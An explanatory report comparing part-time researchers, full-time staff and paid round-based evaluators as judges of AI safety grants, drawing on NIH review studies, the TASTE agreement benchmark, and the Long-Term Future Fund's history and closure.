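# Part-time researchers and full-time staff as judges of AI safety grants

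## What a grantmaker does, and whether experts judge proposals better

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it depends on grants from charitable funders, which use two main kinds of people to judge applications. Some funders rely on active researchers who judge applications for a few hours a week alongside another job. The Long-Term Future Fund, which announced its closure in August 2026, mostly worked this way. Others employ full-time grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field.

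Grantmakers may soon have more money to distribute. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depends on the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and it covers giving to every cause. If 1% of that money went to AI safety, grantmakers would have to evaluate applications for $400 million a year.

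### One small grant from start to finish

Suppose a researcher who has just finished a training fellowship wants six months' salary to test whether a language model's internal activity reveals when the model is deceiving its user. She may apply to a fund, or a grantmaker who has read her work may suggest that she apply. A fund can receive applications with just a web form and an inbox, but a grantmaker who seeks out researchers needs contacts in the field and enough knowledge of it to notice who is missing from the applicants.

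Someone then assesses the work by asking whether the question matters, whether the proposed experiment could answer it, and whether another group has already run it. Even with a free week, a diligent generalist would have to get the answers from somebody who knows the research. Only part of assessing the applicant requires expertise. Reading the applicant's earlier code and papers does, but a generalist could call two former supervisors in an afternoon. A grantmaker who already knows the supervisors will learn more from the call.

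One person may make the decision alone, or several may score the application and vote. After approval, staff check that the purpose counts as charitable and that the fund can legally pay someone in the applicant's country. They then draw up an agreement and send the money. These steps take time and good organisation, but they don't require an opinion about deception in language models. During follow-up, anybody can remind the applicant that a report is due, but only someone who understands the results can tell whether the grant was a good bet and whether to renew it.

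Large science funders give these tasks to different people. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, scientists judge the applications and employees do nearly everything else. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) describes the procedure. Staff assign each application to a committee of active scientists. Up to three members read and score it, the committee drops the weakest third to half without discussion, and all members vote on the rest. An NIH institute then pays for projects in order of score until its budget runs out, departing from that order in fewer than 4% of cases. A fund with only a few people is less able to divide the work this way.

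In AI safety, a *part-time fund manager* has another main job, often research, and judges applications for a few hours a week. A *full-time grantmaker* is an employee whose main job is to find, judge and follow up on grants. Some funders also pay outside *evaluators* to recommend grants in a single round. Four measures help compare these arrangements: the quality of judgement, the response time (days from application to decision), the strain on the people who decide, and *conflicts of interest*, meaning personal, professional or financial ties that could bias a decision. Doing better on one measure can mean doing worse on another, since the researcher who best understands a proposal may well also have the least free time and the most friends among the applicants.

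### What closeness to the work adds

The usual argument for part-time managers is that an active researcher will see things in a proposal that a professional grantmaker misses. This is hard to test because an expert who favours an application from her own area of science may know that it is good, or may want that area to grow. Li's study of the NIH separates these two explanations.

Li assembled 93,558 applications for the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure the quality of rejected applications as well as successful ones, she matched each application's title to papers that the applicant published within about a year of the review, too soon for the grant itself to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers went on to collect.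 In simplified form, she then estimated

funded = a + b·Q + c·R + d·(R × Q) + controls,

where Q is quality and R is relatedness. If related applicants do better whatever their quality, *c* is positive, and that is bias. If decisions follow quality more closely for related applicants, *d* is positive, and that is expertise.

Reviewers probably cite better scientists, so relatedness could reflect quality that the citation counts miss. To address this, Li used the fact that NIH committees have both temporary members and permanent ones, who serve four-year terms and have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members.

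Li found both effects. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. But committees were also better at telling good from bad among related applicants, with the relevant correlation more than 50% higher. On balance, the benefit of the extra information outweighed the harm from bias. Li estimated in this draft that the quality of funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3% if committees had treated related applicants as strangers. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly" dominate the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's summary, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), gives the loss as around 3%.

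That is a small advantage, and citations may overstate it. As Li acknowledges, if well-connected scientists are cited more because of their connections, some favouritism will look like good judgement.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at an American medical school that suggests a different conclusion. The team used a real call for proposals on endocrine disease and randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 researchers from inside and outside the field. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it. The team measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to each proposal by comparing the subject keywords of the evaluator's publications with those of the proposal.

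Experts closer to a proposal's subject scored it lower. The most distant evaluators gave scores about one point higher than the closest, compared with a standard deviation of 1.7 after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that rivalry explained this. The effect was steady across the whole range of distance and similar for senior and junior evaluators. They suggest that closer experts notice more flaws, which is plausible, but they had no measure of true quality and so could not check whether the lower scores were more accurate.

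They also found that the most novel proposals scored lower, which would worry any funder hoping to back unusual ideas. This result is less reliable because it comes from 689 of the scores and depends on a long list of statistical controls. Without those controls, the penalty for novelty shrinks from 2.7 points to a quarter of a point, which could be due to chance.

So closeness helped applicants at the NIH and hurt them at the medical school. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that anonymity may explain some of the difference, since NIH reviewers know whose application they are reading and discuss it in person. AI safety grants resemble the NIH's in that reviewers know who is applying, because a fund cannot judge a request for a salary without knowing who would receive it.

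Neither study compared researchers with professional grantmakers. All the judges were active scientists, and both studies compared those closer to a topic with those further from it. A full-time grantmaker who left research some years ago, or never did any, may be further from the topic than any of these judges. It is reasonable to expect her to be somewhat less accurate on technical proposals, but neither study measured how much less, or how much she could improve by spending longer on each application or asking a specialist.

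### How much one expert's verdict is worth

The best evidence for AI safety itself comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which studied whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. To find out, Baig, Joren and Benton first had to measure how well human researchers agree with each other.

The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, three for each question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

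Before discussion, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that a researcher had both discussed and marked as strongly confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would match the benchmark's label on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate was 83%. The best AI model in the August 2026 tests, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, plus or minus about ten points.

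These agreement rates can be used to estimate how often a single researcher is right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. If each researcher is right 62% of the time, a majority of three would be right only about 68% of the time, and a majority of five about 72%. These figures are probably too high, because researchers who share a blind spot will agree on the wrong proposal.

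The 77% figure describes the clearest cases, which a fund would probably get right anyway. Decisions near the funding line look more like the 53%. However, the proposals in *TASTE* all came from one model and had already been filtered for quality, so the differences between them were subtle. A real fund also receives some applications that nearly everyone would reject, so agreement across all its applications ought to be higher. The researchers spent only 90 minutes on 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. One commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

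Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. These cases make up about a third of the total, and slower reading or an email to the applicant could resolve many of them. But another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. Full-time grantmakers with a whole day for each application would have those disagreements too.

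Scores in the medical experiment were similarly noisy. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators explained 19%. When a single reader decides on an application, the outcome depends to a fair extent on luck, whether that reader is a researcher or a career grantmaker.

### Scientists on loan

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of science, has long brought in "rotators", scientists who leave their university for a limited term to work at the foundation full-time. Many of them are programme officers, who decide on awards. This third option gives the funder full-time staff with recent research experience.

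Rotators cost the NSF more than permanent staff. According to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), a review by Congress's audit office, the main group of rotators made up about 12% of the workforce and 17% of staff costs on average between 2008 and 2017. They stay on their university's payroll, the NSF reimburses most of their salary and benefits, and the federal pay cap does not apply to them. GAO could say little about what rotators contribute, because they work in mixed teams with permanent staff and their contribution is hard to isolate. It recommended that the NSF plan the balance between the two groups and evaluate the results. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) credits rotators with a more diverse workforce and deeper connections to research institutions, but this does not show that they choose better grants.

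Working full-time doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. GAO's *National Science Foundation Conflict of Interest Problems* (1981) noted that short-term programme officers, or rotators, were usually researchers who had received NSF grants or could receive them, and it identified a significant number of problem cases. Forty years later, the foundation's inspector general was still asking for better controls (NSF OIG, 2021). Rotators can also continue their own research during their term and travel back to their home institutions for it, so they remain part of the community they fund.

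### From government science to small grants

The trade-off between information and bias should be sharper in AI safety than at the NIH, because the field is much smaller. The standard remedy for a conflict of interest is *recusal*, in which the person with the tie steps out of the decision. An NIH committee has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, so when one steps out, others who know the subject remain. In a fund with five managers, the person who steps out may be the only one who understood the proposal. The loss from strict recusal there would probably be larger than Li's estimate of 2 to 3%.

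Other features of the NIH hardly transfer to AI safety grants. Its committees use dozens of scientists to review 40 to 80 applications at a meeting, which makes sense when the average grant is $1.7 million but would be excessive for a few months' salary. The NIH also expects R01 applicants to show substantial preliminary results, often from research that is nearly complete. Someone starting out in AI safety may have little to show, so a judge has to rely more on impressions of the person, and personal ties do the most harm to that kind of judgment. Even Li's measure would be hard to apply, since a six-month grant may lead to software or a career change rather than a cited paper.

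The process was also slow. In the period Li studied, committees typically reviewed an application four months after submission, and the money took another four to six months to arrive. On that schedule, a researcher would wait eight to ten months for a grant covering six months' salary.

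## The Long-Term Future Fund: part-time managers and a growing pile of applications

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 and made small grants to individuals and new projects that aimed to reduce catastrophic risks, in later years mostly risks from AI. Its parent, EA Funds, grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In December 2020 the LTFF listed five managers, all volunteers, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, and Asya Bergal, who became chair two months later.

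When Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund ran three rounds a year with about 50 applications in each. As chair, she replaced the rounds with *rolling applications*, which people could submit at any time and the fund decided individually. She described the results in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), when she stepped down. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Bergal still thought the change was right, because it brought in good projects that no other funder would have seen. But the fund had not stayed "fast and reliable". The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, while the mean since the fund began was 54 days, raised by a few very slow responses.

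### An hour or two for each application

Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund, and Bergal suspected that the figure was falling. The number of managers changed often, but as an illustration, five managers, the number in 2020, each working 5 hours a week for 50 weeks would have 1,250 hours a year between them. Spread over 878 applications, that is about 1.4 hours each for reading, calling references, writing up a view and voting on colleagues' cases. The time per application would be 51 minutes if each manager worked 3 hours a week, and just under three hours if each worked 10. With 2020's 211 applications, the same five people at 5 hours a week would have had nearly six hours for each.

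In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a public question session hosted by fund manager Linchuan Zhang, a participating manager gave a somewhat higher estimate of the fund's staffing, at around 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 40 hours a week, that would be 3,000 hours a year, or 3.4 hours per application. The estimate presumably includes Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds and for a long time its only full-time employee.

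An hour may be enough to judge an application that is clearly outside the fund's scope or clearly excellent. It is less likely to be enough for close calls, where more time could settle some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded. Bergal mainly criticized how the fund treated applicants. She had no particular reason to think that its decisions had got worse, but nobody measured their quality.

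### How the chair became the bottleneck

Bergal thought the workload had exposed a weakness in the fund's structure. The managers, herself included, had other jobs and no boss at the fund, so nobody could count on them to work particular hours or keep track of deadlines. Fixed rounds had made the problem bearable, since managers could set aside a busy stretch three times a year. Rolling applications gave each manager many separate deadlines, which required steady hours all year.

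Managers also kept leaving, and their replacements needed more help. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. Each manager had so many applications that most were reviewed by only one manager before the chair gave a second opinion. Bergal therefore had to assign applications, chase deadlines and check most of the verdicts. She didn't increase her hours to match, partly because she had agreed a limit with her employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

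The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022 made things worse. FTX's founders had been major donors to the same causes, so more people applied to the LTFF while less money was available. This made each decision harder, and at least one manager was busy dealing with the aftermath.

Group discussion declined too. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The change probably made the work less enjoyable and may have made close decisions a little less accurate, since one judge is right less often than a majority of three. The chair's check recovered some of that accuracy, but only if she had time to form her own view.

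A questioner proposed automatic deadline reminders and was told that the fund already had them. Zhang suspected that once a manager has ignored one deadline, the next is easier to ignore.

Bergal also stopped requiring managers to publish detailed reports explaining their grants, because they already didn't have enough time to evaluate applications. She hoped they would write the reports voluntarily, but in hindsight she thought it was obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement.

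### Why managers left

Helen Toner and Matt Wage, the previous chair, left during Bergal's time at the fund. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan became permanent managers and left as well. Bergal said people generally left to prioritize their other work. The managers described divided attention more than long hours or exhaustion. Zhang attributed some of the fund's trouble to Bergal's uncertainty about whether an hour there was worth more than an hour at her day job. Zhang also admitted to often feeling, as a manager, that things were not under control at a basic level.

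Kagan was also on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, and the FTX collapse left her without the capacity to work on the fund. She later decided not to return because she had become sceptical of how the fund distributed money.

Gleave left the LTFF but later became a *regrantor* elsewhere, with a budget to grant at his own discretion. Bergal cited him as an example of how people's preferences differ. A regrantor chooses which projects to look at and when, whereas an LTFF manager had to work through whatever applications arrived. This is only one person's choice, but it suggests that some researchers who don't want to handle incoming applications are still willing to judge grants.

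### The case for people who do the work

When he closed the Long-Term Future Fund, Parikh gave its main argument for part-time judges in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He argued that full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical research or the reality of building an organisation. Without many years of earlier experience, they rarely understand an area deeply enough to back an idea that others overlook or look down on. They can also find it hard to change course, because of past commitments and because they have to seek out information that a researcher runs into every day. The fund therefore relied mostly on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded.

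In late 2024 the fund made a "qualitative case" for its survival along similar lines. It always had several managers who knew AI safety well, usually including people working in the field, so it could judge early-stage researchers who had no university post or well-known employer. Most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some accepted applications only at certain times. The LTFF would read any proposal, even an odd one, that had a plausible story about the long-term future. Usually more than two-thirds of each cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, applied to the fund. The fund also offered researchers outside the AI companies some funding independent of those companies, which made it easier for them to criticise the companies' work.

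Much of this is an argument for an open application form and small grants, which a full-time team could also offer. The claim that does depend on part-time researchers is that they spot promising people whom others miss, and the evidence for it is mostly the managers' own list of successes. Bergal named the early MATS programme, the AI safety video-maker Robert Miles and the podcast AXRP among the grants that stood out to her. Those are good examples, but it is hard to say how much the part-time staffing mattered without knowing what a full-time team would have done with the same applications.

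Bergal doubted that good researchers should take on this work at all, and admitted that her doubts had probably made her less effective at recruiting them. A strong researcher who spends five hours a week on applications has about an eighth less working time to give the field, and a fund that wants the best judges will take those hours from the people whose research is most valuable.

Commenting on Bergal's post, Kagan went further and called for fund managers with "more time and less expertise". In her experience, managers with little time relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. They also found it easier to fund an individual than a new organisation with a large budget, which takes longer to assess. If she was right, the managers were judging applicants by reputation because they lacked the time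 to use their expertise.

Bergal replied that she had tried something like this. When she worked with evaluators she considered weaker, they sometimes wanted to reject an excellent project or missed a serious problem. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Parikh had also become less keen on hiring people close to the hiring bar, although he was open to junior positions with more management.

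Their experience is evidence against adding less expert managers to a fund with an overloaded part-time chair, but weaker evidence against adding them to a fund where somebody has time to train them. Bergal acknowledged that she didn't know how much worse the grants would be, or whether faster decisions would make up for it. Kagan noted that she had never done the hiring.

### Fixed dates or fast answers

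JJ Hepburn, who had recently shut down AI Safety Support, described the applicants' side in the discussion thread *Uncommon career advice*. Hepburn had lost sleep waiting for a decision and worrying about when a follow-up email would seem pushy. By the end, the project had run out of money and Hepburn had already given up on it without quite realising.

Hepburn mainly argued that certainty matters more than speed. An applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35. Published averages don't help much, because someone still waiting after the median time can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in another month. Hepburn wanted fixed rounds with a decision date that the fund could easily meet. Donations would close on the same day as applications, so managers would know their budget and could rank the applicants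 against one another. They would have no reason to hold back a good proposal in case more money or a better proposal arrived the next week.

The LTFF had that last problem. In the September 2023 question session, Zhang said managers were holding some applications that met the old standard but not the new one while they waited for more donations. A person answering for the fund thought it should return to rounds if it couldn't hire more full-time staff within a few months.

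Someone on the fund's side replied to Hepburn, arguing against rounds because a good share of the fund's most valuable grants needed very quick answers. Applications also varied widely in how long they took to assess, so a round would delay the easy ones and force managers to reject promising ones they couldn't finish in time. Hepburn accepted this and proposed splitting the services between different funds. Because the LTFF used one form for every kind of request, it couldn't give any applicant a useful estimate of the wait. Hepburn's suggestion seems right for most salary grants, where a researcher can plan around a date three months away, but it requires somebody else to handle the urgent cases.

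The LTFF was probably not slow for a grantmaker, but it was unreliable. Its website promised an answer within eight weeks and typically in four, but a critic in the September 2023 session pointed out that some people waited longer and had to send several emails to find out what was going on. Zhang accepted much of the criticism. Parikh agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations, but he had heard similar complaints about other funders in the field. A participant with fundraising experience guessed that ordinary charitable foundations take three to six months on average, and the NIH was slower still. Hepburn's argument suggests that the unreliability harmed applicants more than the length of the wait did.

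### Friends, housemates and Open Philanthropy

Because the field was so small, the fund expected many applications from people its managers already knew. An early draft of its rules required managers to recuse themselves only for close relatives and for current romantic partners or those from the past year. A separate general policy covered managers' own employers. A manager who was an applicant's housemate or close friend had to disclose the tie but could still vote. Some readers thought this was far too lax.

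The defence was that the fund would lose too much information through recusal. Often only one manager had the knowledge to assess a proposal, and colleagues working a few hours a week couldn't learn what that person knew. If that manager recused themselves, the grant was much less likely to be made. Li found the same trade-off between avoiding bias and using expertise at the NIH.

A later internal policy at EA Funds was stricter. By default, managers recused themselves from both discussion and voting when the applicant was a close friend, close colleague or housemate as well, though they could still give information as a referee would. The policy made an exception when no other good grantmaker could take the application, for example because the only knowledgeable manager lived with the applicant. The fund preferred a conflicted evaluation to none in such cases, but the chair and the head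 of EA Funds had to discuss it first.

Recusal rules deal with one grant at a time, but Kagan worried that, across all the grants, money was moving mainly within existing social circles and with "relatively little supervision". In comments on an EA Funds update, a donor made a cruder version of the complaint, describing the fund as a way for insiders to pay their friends, but later added that this impression might be out of date or unfair. When Zhang asked for examples, the donor declined to discuss specific grants in public. The exchange didn't settle the question, and the decision to drop detailed reports had made it harder for donors to check for themselves.

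The fund also had a tie to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Nick Beckstead, an early manager, had worked at both. In his statement for *EA Funds*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) created, he explained that he had taken the job to make grants he couldn't make at Open Philanthropy, and that he had come across fewer of them than expected. The overlap had grown by 2023, when Bergal and Max Daniel, who chaired a sister fund, both worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on a board of Effective Ventures and met Parikh regularly to advise him. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of its grants, although most of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere.

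Parikh announced a separation from Open Philanthropy in a 2023 EA Funds update. Both chairs would step down, and a different board member would meet with him. Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a temporary match, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. Parikh wanted applicants to depend less on a single funder and to feel freer to disagree with it. The tie had also affected judgement inside the fund, where some managers had told him they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he thought necessary. The separation was incomplete, because ordinary managers could still work at both organisations.

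Parikh estimated that the LTFF could usefully spend $1 million a month. He expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would turn into $360,000, leaving a monthly gap of $640,000. With that gap, the fund would have to spend much more time on fundraising and turn down projects that it considered good. Donors used up the LTFF's full match by December 2023.

Parikh also expected to struggle to replace the chairs. Few people had experience making grants, those who might be good at it had other valuable things to do, and EA Funds had little capacity to manage new staff. Some candidates worried that a close association with effective altruism would limit their careers.

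### The search for a full-time chair

In autumn 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair, with a three-month trial and a salary of $120,000 to $240,000 a year. The fund conceded in the advertisement that relying entirely on part-time managers "reduces reliability and consistency", though it said the arrangement had many advantages. The new chair would set strategy, raise money, make final decisions and manage the other managers, who would mostly stay part-time. This compromise between full-time and part-time management addressed the bottleneck that Bergal had described.

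Among other things, the fund wanted its chair to have a fairly deep understanding of AI alignment or another relevant science, for example from three or more years of research. Someone with that background would have plenty of other offers. Zhang thought the chair didn't need to be among the best scientists, but warned that a non-technical person could end up setting the research agenda without understanding it.

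By late November the fund had assessed a first batch of candidates. Its next payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists Parikh as chair while he was also running EA Funds. The fund received 825 applications over the eleven months to March 2024, about as many per month as in Bergal's last full year of figures, even though it was giving away much less money. It paid out 141 grants worth $5.4 million. Before the closure, the new director of EA Funds wrote that some applicants had waited too long and that the organisation was again hiring full-time leadership for the LTFF.

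### Closure in August 2026

Parikh announced on 11 August 2026 that he and the other managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. He spoke for himself and noted that his colleagues might disagree with parts of the announcement.

One of his reasons was the argument about judgement. Large sums were about to reach AI safety, and many people were calling for more grantmaking capacity. Parikh thought the field needed to get better at noticing and acting on important things that others underrate, more than it needed extra hours of evaluation. He doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to learn that skill. Another reason was that the managers had other work they believed would do more good. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a new platform for distributing grants.

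He also said that many of the grants he was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for CEA, which housed EA Funds by then. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy advocacy. Over time he noticed that he was limiting what he would consider to suit CEA's operations. He called CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to make that trade-off himself.

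The Long-Term Future Fund announcement does not attribute the closure to slow answers or part-time staffing. In it, Parikh defended part-time judges but accepted that dedicated staff help greatly in working through many small grants and coordinating with the people who pay them. The managers' preference for other work resembles the reasons their predecessors gave for leaving, but by 2026 many other funders were also making the kinds of grants that had once been hard to get elsewhere.

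About $3.7 million remained. The managers decided to keep control of three-quarters, roughly $2.8 million, and spend it on existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day with a new team. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that fees were the smaller issue, since many recipients would still be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

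Some of the managers planned to continue part-time grantmaking through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and Parikh became an adviser to the new fund. He had decided not to pass on the LTFF's name because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, a large donor platform, agreed. It wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it could not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to a fund with a different team, and that it would assess the new fund in early 2027, once there were grants to judge.

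## Outside evaluators paid by the round: Lightspeed Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

The LTFF's managers planned to spend most of the fund's last money through Lightcone Commons, the newest of three programmes that pay outside evaluators to judge one funding round at a time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has used this method for years. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, used it for Lightspeed Grants in 2023 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026. The evaluators keep their main jobs, as LTFF managers did, but receive a fee and can stop when the round ends.

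### How a round turns opinions into grants

Each evaluator first states how much an extra dollar would be worth to each project at every level of funding. Suppose an evaluator thinks a dollar to project A is worth 10 points at first, falling steadily to zero once A has $100,000. A dollar to project B is worth 6 points at first, falling at the same rate to zero at $60,000. With $80,000 to distribute, she gives the first $40,000 to A. An extra dollar is then worth 6 points in either project, so she splits the remaining $40,000 equally. A ends up with $60,000 and B with $20,000, and the next dollar would be worth 4 points in either.

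Funders read the evaluators' reasoning and decide how much money each evaluator should direct. Two evaluators will often pick the same project. Under the rule in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the post that launched the platform, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If an evaluator with $1 million wants to give a project $100,000, and another with $3 million wants to give it $150,000, they pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the second evaluator pays the last $50,000 alone. Each pays less than they were willing to give and can put the rest toward the next projects on their list. The rule is meant to end "donor-chicken", Habryka's term in *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* (2023) for donors each waiting to see whether another will pay first.

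The calculation can't be done until everybody has submitted their numbers, so urgent applicants need another route. In a *speculation grant*, one person gives money before the round ends, and the round repays that person's budget if it funds the project. If someone gives a project $10,000 and the round later awards it $50,000, $10,000 goes back to the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor normally has $10,000 less to give next time. Lightspeed called these venture grants, and Lightcone Commons calls them direct grants.

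The system rewards people for predicting what the evaluators will like, which may differ from what is good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that speculation grants exceeded the evaluators' eventual recommendations by a total of $0.59 million, in a round that recommended about $34 million. This gives some idea of how often the two diverge. The sum is small, but SFF's evaluators could also have been wrong about those projects.

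### Lightspeed Grants and its deadlines

Lightspeed had about five evaluators and a budget of $5 million. It invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million, on a form that was supposed to take one or two hours. The form opened in early June and closed on 6 July. Applicants who asked for a speculation grant would hear back within 14 days, and everyone else around the start of August, within 30 to 60 days depending on when they applied.

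The round received about 600 requests, totaling some $150 million at the default amounts and $350 million at the maximum. The original budget would have covered about 3% of the default total. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and thought he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. The round eventually distributed about $10 million, too little to fund all the grants that met his standard.

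The deadlines slipped, but it is not clear how far. On 29 July, Lightspeed emailed more than 200 applicants who had asked for both a fast decision and a full evaluation, telling them that the time for fast grants was over and that they could expect a final answer around 14 August. All of them had applied at least 23 days earlier. In the later forum discussion *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Habryka recalled that everyone had heard about speculation grants within two weeks, and that final decisions came at the deadline or a week or two after it. The first claim seems to conflict with the email, unless those applicants had already received some kind of answer.

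In the same discussion, Hepburn remembered that Lightspeed's decisions took much longer than expected but were still fairly quick. Lightspeed had given a clear date from the start and, in Hepburn's view, handled the delay much better than the LTFF handled its own. One applicant got a decision within a week but was still waiting for the cheque two months later.

Habryka blamed the late final decisions mainly on the funders' side of the process. He had allowed a week for funders to choose their budgets and evaluators, and later thought three weeks was more realistic. Tallinn was busy at the time, and Habryka had no quick way to reach him. Habryka also made administrative mistakes because of the number of applications, and the evaluators had to redo some of their numbers, which added about four days. Paying evaluators makes their work more dependable, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a donor's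 decisions.

The five evaluators received $20,000 each, or 1% of the money distributed between them. Lightcone's own work cost more. Habryka estimated that the round took about eight months of staff time, much of it his, and that repeating it would cost around $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy had told him that it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and it soon stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which was a problem for an organization distributing millions of dollars. Habryka was interested in running Lightspeed again but didn't know how to sustain it.

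The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran its own round at the same time with different evaluators. It noted that the two programmes had similar applicants and that Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Applicants therefore got a second set of judges but depended largely on the same donor.

### Nine minutes for each application

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has been an SFF evaluator four times, described the fund's 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, which is at most nine minutes each. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer on SFF rounds, sometimes several times as long, but even three times the official hours would allow at most 27 minutes per application. He already knew the process and many of the applicants but still felt "starved for time".

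Every evaluator had to skim every application, and at least one had to spend longer investigating each one and write notes. Mowshowitz complained that the procedures made him return to all the applications several times with little benefit. Even with extensive notes, he couldn't keep track of so many projects at once. He thought the process was under a lot of strain and accepted the specific criticisms that another writer, Zack, had published, but his overall view was still positive.

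SFF had already filtered the applications. It normally considered only those that had received a speculation grant, though evaluators could let others in. The speculation grantors therefore also act as gatekeepers, and an application that none of them funds may never reach the main evaluators.

AI tools helped to some extent. In the comments on *Lightcone Commons*, someone from SFF's side counted five to ten uses of AI in the 2026 round. One tool checked evaluators' notes for seven features found in the most useful notes from earlier rounds, and suggested improvements. Mowshowitz saw big gains from changes that SFF made during the round and thought many more would be easy to achieve. Improving notes is a sensible first use for AI, because AI models were still well behind researchers at choosing between safety proposals in the *TASTE* tests.

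### Permission to skip applications

Lightcone Commons deals with the overload by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise and by not requiring them to attend meetings. Mowshowitz, who joined the first round, planned to skip most projects outside his main interests. Other confirmed evaluators included Parikh, Habryka himself, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

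Habryka told evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation, plus 20 to 30 hours in each quarterly round. With four rounds, the first year would take 120 to 170 hours, or about two to three hours a week. That is close to the bottom of the range for LTFF managers, but evaluators can choose which applications to read and drop out after any round.

The drawback of this freedom is that Lightcone Commons may reject applicants whom no evaluator has considered. Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives and give it one to five stars. Their own preferences probably have a lot of influence over where the money goes, because an evaluator with 25 hours and no duty to read everything is unlikely to open many two-star applications. By contrast, SFF's rules guaranteed that at least one evaluator would investigate each application in the round.

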